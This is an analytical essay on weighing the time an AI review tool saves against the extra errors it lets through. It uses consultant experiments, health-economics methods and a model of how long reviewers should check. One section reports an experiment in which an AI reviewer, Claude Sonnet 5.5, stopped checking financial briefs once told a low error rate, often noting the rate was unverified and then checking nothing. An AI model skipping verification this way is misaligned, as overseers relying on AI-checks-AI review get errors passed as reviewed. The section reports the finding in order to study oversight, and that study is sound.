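|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Extra wrong answers per 100 | – | 13.9 | 24.5 |
| Break-even cost of a wrong answer | – | 49 minutes | 47 minutes |

The last row is Lijo's calculation. GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong recommendation within about 48 minutes, not much longer than the whole task took by hand. A company that had invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than that. Graders who didn't know the right answer also found the AI-assisted recommendations more persuasive, even among the wrong ones, which would make the mistakes harder to catch.

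This result comes from GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, on a task the researchers designed to make it fail. One of them wrote in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, on One Useful Thing, that such a task was hard to find even then. The experiment can't show how often a current model would mislead a consultant, but it does show how much a time-saving tool can harm a consultant's work when its answers are wrong but sound right.

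### The same problem in health care

Health economists have compared costs with results this way for decades. Black (1990), in *The CE Plane*, plotted each treatment's extra cost against its extra benefit and drew a line through the origin. The slope of the line is the most anyone is willing to pay for a unit of health, and treatments below the line are worth buying.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (Briggs, O'Brien and Blackhouse, 2002) compares drugs with an implanted device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. The device cost C$49,115 more per patient and added 0.23 years of life, or about C$214,000 per year gained. Whether that's good value depends on how much we would pay for a year of life. Lijo's break-even cost is the same ratio, with minutes in place of dollars and misses in place of years.

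A faster tool that misses more is like a cheaper but less effective treatment, which health researchers rarely study. *Rethinking cost-effectiveness in the era of zero healthcare spending growth* puts only 2% of cost-effectiveness studies in this category. *Much cheaper, almost as good* found that nine of 2,128 comparisons saved at least $100,000 for each year of healthy life lost.

Treatments that are slightly worse but much cheaper than existing ones may be rare, or nobody may bother to propose them. Dowie, Kaltoft and colleagues (2015), in *Caveat emptor NICE*, suspect the second. NICE, which advises England's health service on what to fund, considered value for money only after a treatment had proved effective compared with existing ones, so developers had no reason to propose these. Review tools may involve this trade-off more often, since many organisations buy them to save time.

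### How long should a reviewer check?

The number of misses depends partly on how carefully reviewers check the tool's output. Lijo has a model of how careful they should be. A tool produces a draft, which for a review tool could be a verdict with its reasons, and a reviewer looks for an error in it. The model assumes that:

- a draft contains at most one error that matters, and fixing it always works;
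- the reviewer searches steadily, so the chance of having found an existing error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one;
- the reviewer decides in advance how long to check, and doesn't stop at the first problem;
- the reviewer wants to minimise the total expected minutes, including those that an error would cost somebody later.

Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to fix one, and c the minutes it costs if it gets through. The reasoning then goes as follows:

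1. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error is q × e^(−V/κ).
2. The chance of finding it in the next minute is roughly that number divided by κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes.
3. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile until the chance of an unfound error falls to κ / (c − R). Call this threshold q†.
4. Reaching the threshold takes κ × ln(q / q†) minutes. If q is already below q†, checking doesn't pay at all.

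In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is 5 / 590, or 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A tool that is wrong 1% of the time saves 11.5 minutes per draft compared with one that is wrong 10% of the time, but just as many errors get through because the reviewer checks less. Misses fall only once the tool is good enough that nobody needs to check it. Making errors easier to find is a better way to reduce misses. If κ fell to 2.5 minutes, the share of errors getting through would halve, and checking the less accurate tool's work would take 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3.

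The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If the reviewer stops at the first error, 0.60% get through when the tool is wrong 30% of the time and 0.77% when it is wrong 10% of the time, so the more accurate tool lets slightly more through. The model also leaves out the low-prevalence effect, which could make people miss more as errors become rarer. Lijo hasn't tested the prediction that misses stay flat.

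There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

### Why too much trust is faster and worse

Suppose the tool is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer checks each draft for less than a minute, and errors get through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The shorter check and the repairs that never happen save 12.3 minutes per draft, but the extra errors add 45.8 minutes of work later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The opposite mistake, believing a tool is wrong 10% of the time when it is wrong 1% of the time, wastes only 7 minutes. These amounts depend on the assumptions, but however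 the search for errors works, a reviewer who trusts the tool too much never checks for longer or lets fewer errors through than one who knows its true error rate.

This could explain the consultants' results. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the wrong answers to over-reliance, and Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains". But Lijo points out that someone who trusted GPT-4 as much as its reliability warranted would also have checked little if a wrong answer had few consequences for them. The firm withheld a recognition that affected bonuses from the worst 5% of performers, while at least 15% of every group got the answer wrong, so a wrong answer alone may have had few consequences. Telling some participants how often the model fails on the task would help separate the two explanations.

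### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo's October 2026 experiment on financial briefs, described earlier, was that kind of test, with the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each error that got through as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures in a brief would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 minutes / 600 minutes).

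No errors got through when Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate of 30%, but 22.5% of briefs went out with errors when the stated rate was 3%. In 29 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer looked up nothing. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but later added an average of 135 minutes per brief (22.5% × 600 minutes for each wrong brief).

All of the harm came from reviews in which the reviewer didn't look up a line that exposed the wrong figure. Whenever it did, it corrected the brief. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the error rate as unverified, but 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

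The model of checking was wrong in one prediction, that effort would rise gradually with the error rate. The AI reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, switching between the two close to the 4.5% break-even point.

The test doesn't directly show how people would behave. The AI reviewer followed prices written into its instructions, which human reviewers are rarely given. The test is more relevant to systems in which one AI model checks another's work, where an understated error rate in the instructions could lead the reviewing model to stop checking.

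### What a single price leaves out

Some misses are more serious than others, so the total number can be misleading. Suppose a moderation tool saves one minute on each of 10,000 posts, catches 20 more spam posts and misses two more threats of violence. Total misses fall by 18, so a comparison based on time and total misses would favor the tool. But if catching a spam post is worth 10 minutes of review time and catching a threat is worth 20,000, the tool gains the equivalent of 10,200 minutes and loses 40,000. Counting and weighting each kind of violation separately fixes this problem, although the worst kinds are often too rare to count precisely. NICE similarly varies what it will pay for health benefits, allowing up to ten times its usual rate for treatments of ultra-rare diseases.

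Misses may also harm people outside the organisation. When the Los Angeles court misses a defect, a debtor may have to pay money they don't owe. Few debt defendants respond to the lawsuit, so the court will probably have to revisit few of these mistakes. If it counted only its own staff's time, a miss would add almost nothing to the total, and nearly any time saving would look worthwhile.

Reviewers can be in the same position towards their employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that rational workers may delegate too much to AI and check too little when their incentives differ from the institution's. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who bore only 60 of the 600 minutes would have no reason to check a tool that is wrong 10% of the time.

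Some people would object to converting these harms into minutes. A similar objection in health economics is that cheaper but worse treatments take away something patients already have. Dowie and colleagues reply that people who don't yet know which illness they will get should accept the trade, since the savings pay for better treatment of other illnesses. That reply is weaker for debt cases, because faster processing helps the company that sued, while mistakes harm the debtor. An organisation can set a limit on the most serious misses that applies however much time the tool saves, for example with a non-inferiority margin, and convert the harm from other misses into minutes.

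Saved time has value only if someone uses it. Suppose a tool saves 1,000 minutes but lets one extra violation through. If reviewers spend that time auditing cleared items and find a missed violation every 400 minutes, they catch 2.5, so the organisation ends up with 1.5 fewer misses overall. If the saved time is spread across gaps between items that are too short to use, the organisation has one more miss and no benefit from the tool.

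### The case for stating a price anyway

An organisation's decisions imply how much reviewer time it would give up to avoid a miss, even if it refuses to state a figure. If it adopts the tool that saves 18 minutes per item, it is treating an avoided miss as worth less than 600 minutes. Writing the figure down lets the people who bear the consequences challenge it. It can also expose odd combinations of decisions, such as rejecting that tool while refusing to spend 100 minutes of auditing per miss caught.

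O'Brien, Gertsen and colleagues note that people want more money to give up some health than they would pay to gain the same amount, and suggest putting a higher price on health lost than on health gained. Dowie and colleagues want one price for both. For a review team, giving equal weight to a miss added and a miss avoided seems better when both affect the same people, because the team could adopt the tool, spend the saved time on audits and end up with fewer misses.

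Making a price public lets people argue about who should set it, but doesn't settle the question. NICE (2026) now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year, after the government decided to raise it. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* gives ministers a limited power to set the threshold, despite concerns about political interference.

### When both measures are uncertain

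The break-even point is a ratio of two estimates, and it becomes unstable when the change in misses could be zero. In the heart device example, the 95% interval for extra life ran from −0.12 to 0.57 years, so the cost per year gained has a lower limit of C$86,800 and no upper limit. If the errors in the time and accuracy estimates are unrelated, the same method gives a break-even point of about 27 to 88 minutes for the consultants who got prompting advice, and 17 to 204 minutes for those with GPT-4 alone.

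One way around this is to calculate the net benefit instead of the ratio. That requires a price, and since the right price is unknown, Briggs and colleagues show the result across a range of prices. For a review tool:

net saving per item = minutes saved − extra misses × cost of a miss

Suppose the 18 minutes saved has an interval of 12 to 24, and the three extra misses per hundred items have an interval of −1 to 7. If the two errors are unrelated, the results are:

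| Cost of a miss | Net saving per item | 95% interval | Chance that the tool pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 to 22 | Over 99% |
| 300 minutes | 9 minutes | −4 to 22 | 91% |
| 600 minutes | 0 minutes | −25 to 25 | 50% |
| 1,200 minutes | −18 minutes | −66 to 30 | 23% |

The last column shows the chance that the choice is worthwhile at each possible weight given to a miss, which is the result Briggs and colleagues prefer to report. These chances assume no earlier evidence about the tool. Uncertainty about misses hardly matters when each miss is given little weight, but it dominates when the weight is large, and more timing data would then be almost useless.

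Briggs and colleagues also warn against the common practice of treating a change in misses as zero because it isn't statistically significant, then comparing the workflows on time alone. The change here isn't significant, so that comparison would make the tool look clearly worth using however heavily a miss is weighted, even though the best estimate is a net loss of 18 minutes per item when a miss is counted as 1,200 minutes.

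The default-judgment study looks better, because participants with the tool saved about 1.5 minutes per case and also missed fewer defects. But if we treat the defects as independent, the interval for misses runs from about 9 fewer per 100 cases to 1.2 more. With 1.2 more, the time saved would outweigh the extra misses only if each missed defect did less harm than losing about two hours. A wrong judgment could easily harm a debtor more than that, so the court would benefit more from a more precise estimate of misses than of time saved.
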